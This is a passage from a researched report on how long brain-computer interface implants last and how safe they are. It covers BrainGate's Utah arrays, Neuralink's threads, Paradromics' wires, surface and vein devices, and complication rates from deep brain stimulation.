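The investigators suggest a cause for only two of these four cases, and both causes involve the connector or its wires. BrainGate's arrays connect by wire to a pedestal, a metal socket fixed to the skull that sticks out through the skin. On day 181, one woman knocked her pedestal hard against a headboard. Her array's yield dropped, then slowly and partly recovered.

Another participant's yield rose steeply after a repair on day 190, when conductive glue restored the connections inside the pedestal. Yield collapsed again on day 323, and nobody knows whether the repair had failed. In the person whose yield was always low, the surgeons had probably left the wires under tension, which may have pulled the array up until most of the needle tips rested on the cortex instead of inside it. The remaining sharp decline has no known cause.

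Fully implanted devices have no pedestal, so some of these failures are weak evidence of how long the needles themselves could last. But better connectors might not have prevented the two declines whose cause is unknown.

### Whether the signals stayed useful

Because a count of working electrodes doesn't show whether someone can still control anything with them, Hahn and colleagues examined 634 sessions in which nine participants had steered a cursor towards a target, using 14 arrays in the hand area of the motor cortex. For each movement, they took 300 milliseconds of neural activity from near the start and used a simple decoder to turn it into an arrow. They split the arrow into a part that pointed at the target and a part that was error, then divided the size of the first by the size of the second.

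Nine able-bodied volunteers using an ordinary mouse scored 6.29 on this measure, and a typical array scored about a third of that, or 2.1. If the error is at right angles to the direction of the target, the first push is about 9 degrees off course at a score of 6.29, about 25 degrees off at 2.1, and 45 degrees off at 1. Users can correct the cursor as they watch it move, so even a low score allows some control.

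Eleven of the 14 arrays stayed above 1, the team's threshold for meaningful decoding, throughout the study. The average score rose slightly over time, by 0.34, and three arrays peaked above 4.5. The three arrays that didn't stay above 1 had low scores by the end of the first year and never recovered. One of them was in the hand area of the same man's brain as one of the best arrays in the study, so differences between people or their illnesses can't fully explain why some arrays do so much better than others.

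The analysis may overstate how well the arrays worked because of the data it leaves out. It excludes the first five participants, including two of the three people whose yield fell sharply, because the trial had not kept suitable recordings of their cursor control. It also excludes periods when the decoder worked so badly that the user probably could not steer consistently, for example when the cursor was stuck in a corner. But a sharp fall in yield did not always end cursor control. The woman who hit the headboard was still moving and clicking a cursor 1,000 days after her operation, according to an earlier BrainGate paper.

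*Long-term intracortical microelectrode array performance in a human* (Colachis et al., 2021) reports a similar pattern over five years in one participant outside this group. Signal quality fell quickly in the first year, but control of the BCI stayed good.

Control can stay good as signals fade, for several reasons. A decoder combines signals from many electrodes, and accuracy rises only with the logarithm of their number, so losing some electrodes reduces accuracy only slightly. Decoders can also use the total power in the frequency range of spikes, which captures spikes too small to count individually. One participant in Hahn's study had a low yield throughout, but this method still worked well. Engineers can also retrain the decoder as signals change, and may not have to do so often. On eight of the 11 useful arrays, the relation between neural activity and intended movement stayed fairly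 similar over a month.

### Comparison with monkeys

Utah arrays seem to last longer in people than in monkeys. More than half of the human arrays kept a yield of at least 20% over the first three years, while fewer than 15% did in the monkey study that Hahn and colleagues use for comparison. The classic 2013 monkey study had even worse results, but connector faults caused many of its failures. People can take better care of their connectors than monkeys do, which may explain part of the difference.

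The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figure leaves out an array once its recordings stop. Only five participants had their implants for three years, so the figure for the third year is based on at most eight arrays. Two of the three people whose yield fell sharply had their implants removed before then, so that figure excludes them.

### Why the records give a minimum life

Of the 14 BrainGate participants, seven died, six had their implants removed and one was still taking part. If someone dies with a working array, the record shows only that the array lasted at least that long, which statisticians call censoring. The man who had implants the longest died after 2,780 days with two arrays that had given useful signals throughout, so 7.6 years is a minimum for their lifespan.

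Censoring also means that fewer and fewer people remain to provide evidence about the later years. The participant still enrolled counts here up to day 1,710, where the analysis stopped:

| Years after surgery | Participants with the implant still in place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 |

A low number of failures can therefore mean either that arrays last or that people weren't followed long enough to see them fail. Seven of the nine people in the cursor analysis kept at least one useful array past the first year, and none of them lost it during the study. Their implant time after the first year totaled about 17 years. If users lose control at a constant rate λ per year, the chance of seeing no losses in n years of observation is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n, or 18% a year for 17 years of observation.

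The data are therefore consistent with a failure rate close to zero, but also, barely, with a rate at which half of users would lose control within four years. Even this range assumes that the risk stays the same as the implant ages, which would be wrong if the device wears out.

Censoring also gives misleading results if records tend to end because the array is working badly. A death from ALS is probably unrelated to how well the array works, but someone whose array is failing has less reason to keep it, so removals may hide failures. The study's table of participants lists six people whose implants were removed but doesn't give the reasons.

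### Nearly two years of daily use

BrainGate's research sessions usually lasted two to five hours and took place about twice a week, much less than someone would use an implant they depended on. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with ALS who relied on his implant every day. The same group had decoded his speech in 2024, using four Utah arrays with 256 electrodes in total. He joined the trial too late to be included in Hahn's analysis.

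Over 22.6 months he used the system for 3,801 hours and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. For the first nine months, he needed a research assistant present to use it. From day 281 his carers could connect it themselves in about 20 minutes. He then used it on 364 of 397 days, for an average of nine and a half hours a day. The 3,801 hours include time when the system was on but idle, and roughly 300 hours with an assistant present.

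In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, the participant, Casey, recalls that speech "was only half of the puzzle", because he also needed a computer mouse to work independently. The same arrays let him control one, although they sit in the speech area of his brain. He kept a full-time job throughout.

Steady performance is limited evidence that an array is durable, because changes in the software and the user could make up for some loss of signal. Casey's speech decoder retrained itself in the background, and on day 600 the team replaced it with a more accurate type. He also switched from trying to speak aloud to mouthing words silently, which took less effort and raised his speed from about 30 words a minute to more than 50.

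The team's measurements of the signals are more convincing. Throughout the first 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array could detect spikes at least twice a second. This looks far better than the 35.6% in Hahn's study, but Card and colleagues counted spikes while the participant was trying to speak, when those neurons are especially active. His arrays' iridium oxide tips may also have helped, judging by the removed arrays that Bjånes and colleagues compared. All 20 arrays in Hahn's study had platinum tips.

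The pattern of activity was also stable. For each day, the team measured how much each electrode's signal changed when he spoke, then compared the patterns from different days on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On three of the four arrays, the similarity stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array responded little to speech and was more useful for controlling the cursor.

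In the *Peer Review File* published by the journal, one reviewer asked for impedance measurements. The team added them, and they show impedance declining slowly, as it has with Utah arrays in other people. The team replied that lower impedance doesn't necessarily mean worse decoding, which fits Hahn's data. But the team did not systematically assess wear on the device, so the study can't show how close the electrodes are to failing.

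The same reviewer asked whether anyone had checked Casey's accuracy ratings of his own sentences. Nobody could, because only he knew what he had meant to say. He rated 92% of 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct after any corrections he made, but only 53% were completely correct before correction. "Mostly correct" meant that more than about two thirds of the words were right, and he put "very decision because you will see so many jokes" in that category. In tests with set sentences, where the team knew the intended words, the latest decoder got 99.2% of words right.

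The reviewers also noted that the system needs a bulky cart with four computers, and that he worked its menus mainly with an eye tracker, although people with late-stage ALS often lose control of their eyes. These limits of the equipment around the implant matter less for durability than the study's having only one participant. Videos from day 874 show him still using the system, so his arrays have worked for at least 2.4 years.

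### Up to ten years of stimulation

The longest human record comes from arrays that stimulate the brain. *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans* (Greenspon, Hobbs and colleagues, 2026) reports on five people with spinal cord injuries, each with two Utah arrays in the brain's touch area. The participants had had their implants for two to ten years each, 27 years combined. Over that time, the team delivered more than 168 million pulses of current, which made the participants feel touch on their hands.

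At the end, the number of working electrodes had fallen by about 21%, and 64% of the electrodes could still reliably produce a sensation. In the person who had had the implant for ten years, 60% still worked. Ten years is the longest any of these studies has followed a Utah array in a person, and it may be the longest anyone has had one.

The electrodes wore out gradually. The smallest current that a participant could feel rose by about 3.5 microamperes (millionths of an ampere) a year, or 35 over a decade at that rate. A stronger current can make up for this, but only up to the safety limit. UPMC (2026), the Pittsburgh hospital group, said in announcing the results that the electrodes deteriorated faster late in the study, so a projection from the early years would be too optimistic.

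The participants also received very little stimulation for the time they had their implants. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, put the total at 623 hours, or just under four minutes per person per day. The sessions were closely monitored, with limits set in advance. A two-way merger might need to stimulate the brain for most of the day, and ten years at four minutes a day can't show whether electrodes or brain tissue would tolerate that. This limitation matters less for recording, which passes no stimulating current through the electrode.

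The results also don't show that the electrodes could still record after ten years. Producing a sensation takes only enough current to make some nearby neurons fire, but recording requires a neuron close enough for its spikes to stand out from the noise.

### What a planner can assume

Utah arrays implanted today would probably provide about three years of useful recording for most people, provided that the wiring survives and engineers keep the decoder up to date. Five years is plausible, but the evidence comes from few people. Ten years of stimulation is possible, since one person has reached it, but there is no good reason to treat that as the average. These studies offer no human evidence beyond ten years.

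A simple projection from Hahn's averages gives a more optimistic but uncertain estimate. Yield fell by about 2.5 percentage points a year, and at that rate the remaining 34% would take more than 13 years to disappear. But the average combines slow declines with sudden failures, few participants were followed past year three, and the stimulation study suggests that wear can speed up.

A planner should also allow for early failures. Two of the nine people in the cursor analysis had no useful decoding after their first year. Both had received a single array in June 2011. All seven people who had surgery later kept at least one useful array, and five of them had two arrays in the hand area. Surgical practice and manufacturing may have improved, but a second array also provides a backup, though it requires another insertion. The man with one good array and one bad one has already benefited from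 having two.

In these studies, an array counts as useful if it helps someone who can't move a mouse. A healthy person would get little from an array that steers a cursor a third as accurately as a hand does, even if it lasted for decades. For a healthy person, an implant's useful life would end when it was no longer better than the alternatives, which could happen long before the last electrode failed.

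An array that works for three to five years could be enough for a volunteer who helps to train an AI. But someone who wanted to keep pace with AI from age 30 to 80 would need four replacements if each array lasted ten years, and nine if each lasted five. None of these studies tested whether a second or third array in the same place would work as well as the first.

Better follow-up could narrow the range considerably. If researchers saw no failures in 60 years of combined use across all participants, they could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 5% a year. With no failures in 150 years, that limit would fall to 2%. Following 30 people for five years or 150 people for one year would provide 150 years of use, but the one-year study couldn't show how arrays wear in year eight. Some participants therefore have to stay in a study for a decade or more.

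The measurements would also have to be comparable. Xing and colleagues call for studies across several hospitals and a long-term register of patients, with a shared set of core data on each person's health, the state of the device and how its use ended. To track durability, a register should also define failure before the first operation and record why each implant was removed. Participants could repeat the same short task every few months, and researchers could analyse the recordings with the same simple decoder each time, so that better software would not hide a fading signal.

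## Whether newer implants last longer

The Utah array has been in use longer than newer implants, so its longer track record does not show that it is the better design. Florian Solzbacher, co-founder of the array's maker, Blackrock Neurotech, told The Debrief for *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review* that the company has supported more than 50 long-term human implants, some for over a decade. Newer companies can't match that record yet, but they argue that their designs eliminate the causes of failure by using softer or tougher electrodes, devices that stay out of the brain tissue, or living cells that grow into it.

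### Why Neuralink's threads pulled out

Neuralink's implant is a disc 23 millimetres across and about 8 millimetres thick that replaces a piece of skull. Its 64 threads, with 16 electrodes each, run from the disc a few millimetres into the motor cortex. They are too thin and floppy for a surgeon to handle, so a robot pushes them in with a needle, steering around blood vessels. It can set the depth of each thread separately. The threads bend so that they can move with the brain.

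Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first participant in January 2024. About a month after surgery he lost much of his control over the computer. He suspected a software bug, but Neuralink analysed the signals and found that 85% of the threads had moved out of position (Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*). About 870 of the 1,024 electrodes no longer worked. Arbaugh asked whether the company could remove, fix or replace the implant, but its medical team preferred to avoid another brain operation and learn more from this one (Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*). Neuralink first disclosed the problem on 8 May, in a single paragraph of a blog post (Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*).

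In a live update that July, Neuralink (2024) suggested several mechanical causes. Some air usually enters the skull during brain surgery, and in Arbaugh's case a bubble drifted under the implant and pushed the brain away from it, which may have used up some of the slack in the threads. The implant also left a gap above the brain. The human brain also moves much more than the brains of the animals the company had tested. With the skull open, the surgeons saw it rise and fall by about 3 millimetres in total with the patient's heartbeat and breathing. A movement of that size could pull out most of a thread that had no slack left.

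This explanation is plausible, though it comes from the company and is based on one person. Scar tissue probably did little to loosen the threads, because they came loose within weeks and the tissue that lifts Utah arrays usually takes much longer to grow. Thin, flexible electrodes could therefore still do less long-term damage than rigid ones, provided they stay in place.

Neuralink restored Arbaugh's control without changing the hardware. It modified the recording algorithm to respond better to the combined activity of many neurons, improved the translation of those signals into cursor movements, and reworked the interface. With about 15% of his channels working, Arbaugh then doubled the previous record for cursor control by brain implant, and in some weeks he used the device for 70 hours. The remaining threads had stabilised by August 2024, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress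 Update*.

His recovery is more evidence that good control can hide a large loss of electrodes. It also shows the value of having many to begin with. After losing 870, Arbaugh still had about 154, more than four times the 34 or so that worked on an average BrainGate array. But a large number of electrodes is no guarantee of a large number of working ones. Casey, the man with ALS who used Utah arrays at home, had only 256 electrodes, and more than 230 of them could still detect spikes after 19 months. (The teams may define a working electrode differently, so these comparisons are rough.)

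### What changed for the second participant

Surgeons often lower the carbon dioxide in a patient's blood during brain surgery, which shrinks the brain and gives them room to work. For the next operation, Neuralink planned to keep carbon dioxide normal or slightly high so that the brain would stay at full size, leaving no space for an air pocket. The surgeon would also shape the opening in the skull so that the bottom of the implant sat flush with the inside of the bone. This would bring the implant closer to the brain and reduce the tension on the threads.

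The company also changed where it placed the threads. It had optimised a single depth using its animal data. Now it would insert threads at a range of depths, so that some electrodes would still reach the right layer of cortex if the threads slipped, and the company could use the deepest threads to tell how far they had slipped. It would also aim for the crest of a fold in the cortex, because a thread near the side of a fold can run parallel to the layer it should cross and miss it entirely.

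The second participant, Alex, had his surgery in July 2024. The following month, Neuralink reported that none of his threads had retracted. This is encouraging because Arbaugh's had come loose within about the first month, but it is a very early result.

Musk estimated at the time that roughly 400 of Alex's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* treated the figure as a sign of serious trouble, but it may not be one. The BrainGate arrays had an average yield of 41% in their first three months, because an electrode can be in perfect condition and still have no active neuron within range. Inserting threads at several depths also means that some electrodes will miss the best layer. If 400 is right, and if Musk was counting roughly what BrainGate counts, Alex's electrodes were about as likely to work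 as those on a new Utah array, and he had ten times as many. Judging their durability requires knowing how many of the 400 still work today.

### What Neuralink has reported since

Neuralink's January 2026 update, *Two Years of Telepathy*, announced 21 participants, according to the company's list of its publications. Neuralink also said that a primary aim of the larger trials was to "better understand these variations", apparently meaning differences between participants, and to improve the hardware and surgery for everyone (The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients*). That is a fair admission that results differ from person to person, but outsiders would need each participant's working electrode count and complications over time to learn how much.

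The most relevant report since then appeared in October 2026. Engineers trained software on 50,000 hours of unlabelled brain recordings, and the resulting decoders worked for weeks without recalibration and set a record of 11.32 bits per second. That stability is useful to anyone who relies on an implant, but it is weak evidence about how long the threads last, because software can make up for failing electrodes.

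Neuralink's trials already provide a good deal of information about early failure. The company had three participants in February 2025, 21 in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when it announced its pivotal trial. If people joined at a steady pace, they have lived with their implants for about 35 years in total. If none of the implants had failed, the failure rate would probably be below about 9% a year. But whether any has failed depends on how failure is defined, since Arbaugh lost most of his threads and kept control of his cursor. His surgery, the first, was in January 2024, so nobody has had a Neuralink implant for three years, and the trials cannot yet show what happens in the fifth year.

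No full peer-reviewed account of these human results had appeared by the start of December 2026. In October 2025, Michael Lawton, who heads the hospital where Arbaugh had his surgery, said Neuralink had submitted a paper on its first three participants, including safety outcomes, to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On 1 December 2026 The Drey Dossier, a critical commentator on Substack, noted that the paper still hadn't come out, and Neuralink's own list doesn't include such a paper. The closest item is an October 2026 report in the journal *Muscle & Nerve* of early speech results that the company shared at a meeting on ALS. The delay might reflect slow review, requests for more data or a rejection, so it is not evidence of bad results, but readers have to rely on the company's account of them. By comparison, BrainGate's record of 14 people came out in *Nature Medicine* in November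 2026 (Hahn, *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*).

### Threads through an intact dura

In Neuralink's earlier operations, surgeons cut away the dura before the robot inserted the threads. The robot pushed the threads straight through the dura for the first time in May 2026, at Toronto Western Hospital, and the company announced the result at the end of June.

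The dura can be more than ten times thicker than a thread is wide, and it hides the blood vessels and the moving surface of the brain. According to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*, Neuralink dealt with this by redesigning the needle and practising on synthetic dura. The team used a fluorescent dye that makes blood flow visible to find the vessels, and optical coherence tomography, which measures distance with light, to track the brain's surface. The participant was controlling a cursor within an hour of surgery.

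Neuralink presents the method mainly as a safer and more repeatable operation, and a step towards automating it. The method could make implants more or less durable. An intact dura might help keep air out and hold the brain in place, which would address two of the suspected causes of Arbaugh's problem. But each thread now passes through a membrane that the brain slides beneath, which could create a new point of strain. Cursor control after an hour isn't evidence of durability, because Arbaugh's implant also worked well at first. Measuring the effect would require repeated counts of working electrodes over many months.

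### Paradromics' metal wires

Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, has taken almost the opposite approach to materials. Its Connexus implant has hundreds of stiff platinum-iridium wires, each 40 micrometres thick, which reach 1.5 millimetres into the cortex. The wires are attached to a module that lies under the dura, directly on the brain, and a lead connects the module to a transceiver elsewhere in the body. The wires and module can therefore move with the brain, whereas Neuralink's threads have to span the gap between the moving brain and a device fixed in the skull.

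Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, also argues that its sealed titanium casing will keep out the body's warm, salty fluid, and that Neuralink's plastics probably won't in the long run. Its stronger point is that pacemakers and deep brain stimulators have used platinum-iridium for decades without much corrosion. But those devices deliver current and don't have to stay within a tenth of a millimetre of a living neuron to be useful. Preventing corrosion also wouldn't stop the neurons beside the metal from dying.

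In October 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced more than four years of stable recording from two sheep. The latest recordings shown in its *Preclinical Research and Neural Signal Stability* come from day 1,470 in one sheep and day 1,443 in the other, the latter 18 days short of four years. The team implanted arrays of wires in the part of the cortex that processes sound, played the sheep pure tones, and used software to identify each tone from the neural signals. Accuracy held up for the whole period, the arrays did not shift, and the sheep remained healthy.

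Sheep are a better test than the rats and mice used in most research on scarring, because their brains are folded like a human's and they live long enough for a study of many years. Four years without a visible decline is a good result. In the classic monkey study, the signal was fading fast enough to vanish after about eight years, and a decline that fast should have been obvious in the sheep by now.

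However, the company's measure of signal quality could stay high even as the number of detected neurons fell. The measure divides the average size of the spikes by the background noise, and the ratio stayed above 5. A spike counts only if it crosses a threshold of 4.5 times the noise level, so a neuron whose signal becomes too weak drops out of the average instead of lowering it. Paradromics compares its result with 1.5 to 4 for Utah arrays in monkeys, but those arrays were in a different part of the brain in a different species. Identifying a tone is also an undemanding test, since software could probably still do it after losing many electrodes. There are also no recordings between about day 600 and day 800, when the team focused on other animals.

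Those other animals were six sheep with the complete implant, including the transceiver. The planned study lasted 26 weeks and logged 6,100 hours of active use, or about five and a half hours per sheep per day. Paradromics has continued it for nearly two years. Accuracy averaged about 80% with seven tones, compared with 14% for guessing. Researchers removed the devices from three sheep on schedule to examine the device or the tissue, so the latest figures come from at most three animals. The tissue from the sheep whose devices were removed could be at least as informative as the recordings.

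*A brain implant is not a product until it lasts*, in the newsletter BCI, Decoded (2026), notes that the announcement links to no underlying paper and gives too little detail for anyone to check the decoding test. It adds that a durable system needs working power, software and external equipment as well as stable signals. Paradromics' chief medical officer, Stephen Ryu, went much further than the data when he said they show that a single implant lasting as long as the patient needs it is "achievable". Four-year results from two sheep make a ten-year implant more believable, but they can't establish that an implant would last 40 years in a person.

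Researchers have only begun to collect human data. In June 2026 Paradromics (2026) announced the first implant in its feasibility trial, in a woman with motor neuron disease at the University of Michigan. The trial will follow her for six years, according to University of Michigan Health, so by 2032 the company could have the kind of record in a human that it now has only in animals.

### Devices that stay out of the tissue

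Synchron's Stentrode and Precision Neuroscience's surface sheet do not penetrate the cortex, so they don't tear its tissue and have no threads that can pull out of it. But they sit farther from the neurons than penetrating electrodes do, so they cannot follow single cells.

The Stentrode records through the wall of a vein, so it loses a severe amount of detail, though the signal can be enough to make selections on a screen. Its durability also depends on the vein staying open around the stent for as long as the device is there. Blackwell (2026), in *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them*, reports no safety events in six patients over twelve months. This is promising for a device that might outlast a penetrating array, but "no safety events" doesn't specify which complications the trial counted, and one year is too short to show how the vein or the signal would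 fare over ten.

Precision's Layer 7 keeps much more of the signal. Hale (2025), in *Precision Neuroscience study explores first human recipients*, describes it as a film about the size of a postage stamp with 1,024 electrodes. A surgeon can slide it under the skull through a narrow slit. G-MedTech's *Precision Neuroscience Demonstrates First High-Bandwidth Brain-Computer Interface Without Open Surgery* credits surface arrays with performance previously associated only with penetrating electrodes. That may be right for some tasks, given how fast surface arrays have decoded speech, but not for any task that depends on following single cells.

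Unlike Neuralink, Precision has published its first human results in a peer-reviewed journal, *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The team mapped brain activity in five patients during surgery they were having anyway (Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*), so the follow-up covers only the operation. The device's US clearance allows it to stay in the body for no more than 30 days. The paper is good evidence that the film records well and can stimulate the brain, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the film would last. A device that does not pierce the cortex should at least be easier to remove and replace.

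### Living cells instead of wires

A more radical idea is to use neurons instead of wires to reach into the brain. Researchers grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex. Over some weeks, the neurons send fibres down into the brain and form connections with the cells there, so the machine only has to communicate with the neurons on the surface. Every wire pushed into the brain displaces some tissue, which limits how many wires the brain can tolerate, but it already accommodates neurons' fibres.

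Neuralink received a US patent on such a device on 17 November 2026. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), the transplanted neurons carry genes that make them glow when active and fire when lit, so a camera can read from them and a light source can write to them. The patent also covers a version that uses electrodes. In the mouse experiments behind the patent, the layer of new cells doubled in thickness over two weeks and then stayed the same, and after about four weeks its activity looked like that of ordinary cortex.

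Eleven mice then learned to raise and lower a tone for a water reward by changing the activity of selected transplanted cells. As a group, they did better than chance by the third day of training. Sending information into the brain was harder. Three of seven mice learned to respond when researchers shone light on the cells, after 21 days on average. According to the patent, the other four failed because too few cells had taken up the light-sensitive gene.

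Science Corporation, founded by two of the patent's inventors after they left Neuralink, is developing its own version. In a 2024 preprint, its researchers described placing about 90,000 mouse neurons in tiny wells on a piece of glass, one per well, and laying the glass face down on a mouse's brain. Five of nine mice learned to report when light switched the cells on, and they learned as quickly as mice whose own neurons the team had made sensitive to light. The company hopes to test a device in a person within 16 months, for a disease it has not named.

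Neurons can survive for a lifetime, so this approach could in principle solve the durability problem where electrodes meet the brain. The evidence so far covers only weeks, and only about half of the wells in Science's device still held labelled neurons after three weeks. The transplanted cells would also need protection from the recipient's immune system, and the lights, cameras or electrodes above them would still have to survive in the body. Neuralink has not disclosed whether it is still working on the idea, so its patent is better evidence of its past work than of its plans.

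### What would show that an implant lasts ten years

The records for these devices differ so much in kind that ranking them would be misleading:

| Device | Followed | Longest follow-up | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's threads | More than 30 people | Under 3 years | Company updates |
| Paradromics' wires | 2 sheep | About 4 years | Company data |
| Paradromics' complete implant | 6 sheep, at most 3 still implanted | Nearly 2 years | Company data |
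| Synchron's stent | 6 people | 12 months | Blackwell |
| Precision's surface film | 5 people | During surgery | Journal paper |
| Science's living cells | Mice | 3 weeks for cell survival | Preprint |

The review *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* describes similar problems with the safety evidence for penetrating, surface and vein devices. Participant groups are small and sometimes overlap, and researchers count exposure differently across studies and have examined few removed devices. The review does not treat any of these designs as generally safe.

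The clearest evidence that an implant can last ten years would be a group of people who all received the same design and could all still use it a decade later. The group wouldn't have to be large. If a share p of implants lasts ten years, the chance that all n implants in a group do so is pⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a lower limit for p of 0.05^(1/n). Five successes out of five would therefore show with 95% confidence that more than half of such implants last ten years, and 29 out of 29 would show that more than 90% do. Neuralink already has enough participants for the 29-person test, but none of them has had the implant for ten years yet.

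A trial's results have to account for everyone who started it. BCI, Decoded gives an example from outside the brain, a trial of Science Corporation's retinal implant. In that trial, 38 people received the implant. After three years the company could assess the vision of 18 of them, and 14 of those 18 (78%) had improved by the target amount. The share of all 38 who improved could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the other 20 did, to 89%, if all of them did. A brain implant trial that lost touch with half its participants would leave the same uncertainty about durability, however good the signals from the other participants looked.

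As with Utah arrays, the tests would need a fixed task and an unchanged decoder. Testing an implant that sends information into the brain would require years of heavy stimulation, which none of the newer devices has yet undergone in people.

If they keep their implants, Arbaugh will reach ten years in January 2034, and the other participants announced by January 2026 will reach ten years by early 2036. By then Neuralink will probably have changed the threads, the needle and the operation several times. Each change might make the implant last longer, but the new version will start with no record of how long it lasts. In 2036, the only design with ten years of evidence may therefore no longer be sold.

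## The risks of surgery, removal and replacement

For a merger to work, implants also have to be safe enough for healthy people. The fullest safety record for electrodes in the human cortex comes from BrainGate, which also supplied much of the evidence on how long Utah arrays last. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers the trial's 14 participants from 2004 to the end of 2021. All were paralysed or very weak in all four limbs, six from a spinal cord injury, six from ALS and two from a brainstem stroke. Together they had lived with their implants for 12,203 days, or about 33 years.

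### Complications in the BrainGate trial

The investigators recorded 342 adverse events and judged 274 of them unrelated to the device. Most of those were problems common in people with paralysis, such as urinary infections, pneumonia and pressure sores. Of the 68 device-related events, 35 affected the skin around the incision or the pedestal on the skull. Many of these were irritation caused by carers cleaning the site too vigorously. One participant needed antibiotic tablets for a skin infection there, and nobody had a device-related infection in the bone or brain.

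Six of the 68 events were serious, or about one for every five and a half years of implant time. Serious events are usually those that cause or threaten to cause death, hospital care, lasting disability or an operation.

Rubin and colleagues describe four emergencies. Two people had seizures four days after surgery. Both had old brain injuries, and neither had received a full course of preventive medication. A third, who had a history of blood clots in the lungs, had stopped taking his blood thinner for the operation and had another clot on the third day. More than 18 months after surgery, the fourth developed seizures that would not stop until doctors used anaesthetics. Doctors never found the cause. The seizures started in the temporal lobe, and the area around the array was less involved, which is weak evidence that the array did not cause them. All four recovered and could continue in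 the trial.

The trial's main safety measure was whether the device led to death, permanent disability or removal for safety reasons within a year. None of these outcomes occurred in the 12 people who reached one year, and the other two died of ALS before then. In all, six participants died of their underlying illness while enrolled, and the investigators linked none of the deaths to the implant.

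By the end of 2021, surgeons had removed the arrays of five participants and only the pedestal of a sixth. All six had chosen removal as they left the trial. This partly explains the six removals that Hahn's later table lists without reasons, though fading signals may have influenced the participants' choice.

At least one person outside BrainGate had an implant removed for a medical reason. *Estimating Risk for Future Intracranial, Fully Implanted, Modular Neuroprosthetic Systems* (Bullard, Hutchison and colleagues, 2020) reports that surgeons at the University of Pittsburgh took it out after 987 days because the skin had pulled back around the pedestals.

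### What 14 people cannot show

The calculation that put an upper bound on the failure rate of Utah arrays also applies to complications. If none of n people has a given complication, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 14 people, that bound is 21% (the exact figure is 19%). So although none of the 14 had a brain infection or died from the implant, the true rate of either could still be almost one in five.

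Even if none of the hundred or so people thought to have brain implants had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 people without a single case, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. Rates for events that did happen are just as uncertain. Two of 14 people had seizures soon after surgery, which is 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 43%.

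Rubin and colleagues calculate that their study had less than a 1% chance of detecting a doubling in the normal rate of infection inside the skull. Bullard and colleagues calculated how many people a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting that Utah arrays cause more bleeding than deep brain stimulation does. The trial would need 267 people if the arrays doubled the rate of bleeding and 25 if they multiplied it by five, and BrainGate had fewer than 25.

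Paralysis also hides some kinds of harm. The BrainGate arrays sit in the motor cortex, and participants accepted the risk that surgery would make their paralysis worse. Nobody observed this, but a small loss of dexterity would be impossible to see in someone who can barely move. Bullard and colleagues cite an experiment in which healthy rats with electrodes in the motor cortex crossed a ladder more slowly than other rats and slipped more often. Monkeys with implants have shown no such problem. If implants do cause a small loss of dexterity in people, it might first be noticed in a healthy volunteer who uses their hands for something precise, such as playing the piano.

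### Evidence from deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is the obvious place to look for larger numbers. Surgeons pass a lead several centimetres into the brain through a small hole in the skull, then run a cable under the skin of the neck to a battery-powered pulse generator in the chest. Bullard and colleagues pooled 240 publications covering 34,089 patients:

| Complication | Share of patients |
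|---|---|
| Infection | 3.79% |
| Lead moved | 3.49% |
| Lead broke or failed | 2.53% |
| Bleeding | 2.49% |
| Skin broke down over the hardware | 2.46% |
| Pulse generator failed | 2.33% |
| Cable failed | 1.95% |
| Any of these | 7.68% |

The paper's discussion gives a total of 19.04%, but that is the sum of the seven rates, so it counts a patient with both an infection and a broken lead twice. The 7.68% may be too low because many publications reported only some kinds of complication. A separate meta-analysis of 5,114 patients found hardware complications in 10.45%, including infection in 5.12%, according to *Preventive effect of intraoperative antiseptic irrigation on surgical site infections*.

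Bleeding is the complication surgeons fear most. *Comprehensive characterization of intracranial hemorrhage in deep brain stimulation* (Cheyuo, Vetkas and colleagues, 2024) found bleeding in 2.9% of 13,056 patients. About half of the bleeds caused symptoms, and the rate did not change over the decades the review covers. Strokes from a blocked vessel are much rarer. *Risk of Cerebrovascular Events in Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* (2025) counted two among 2,788 patients with electrodes in the most common target, but five among 252 patients with electrodes in another.

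Most people who bleed do not suffer lasting harm. Sajonz, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Cerebral Intraparenchymal Hemorrhage due to Implantation of Electrodes for Deep Brain Stimulation*, examined 435 operations at a hospital in Freiburg. Bleeding into the brain tissue followed 17 of them. Two patients were left with a permanent movement problem and one died. Those three cases make up 0.7% of operations, close to the rate of about 1% for permanent surgical harm given in *Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of substance use disorders*. In Cheyuo's review, the death rate from all causes was 0.4%, and bleeding caused about a fifth of those deaths.

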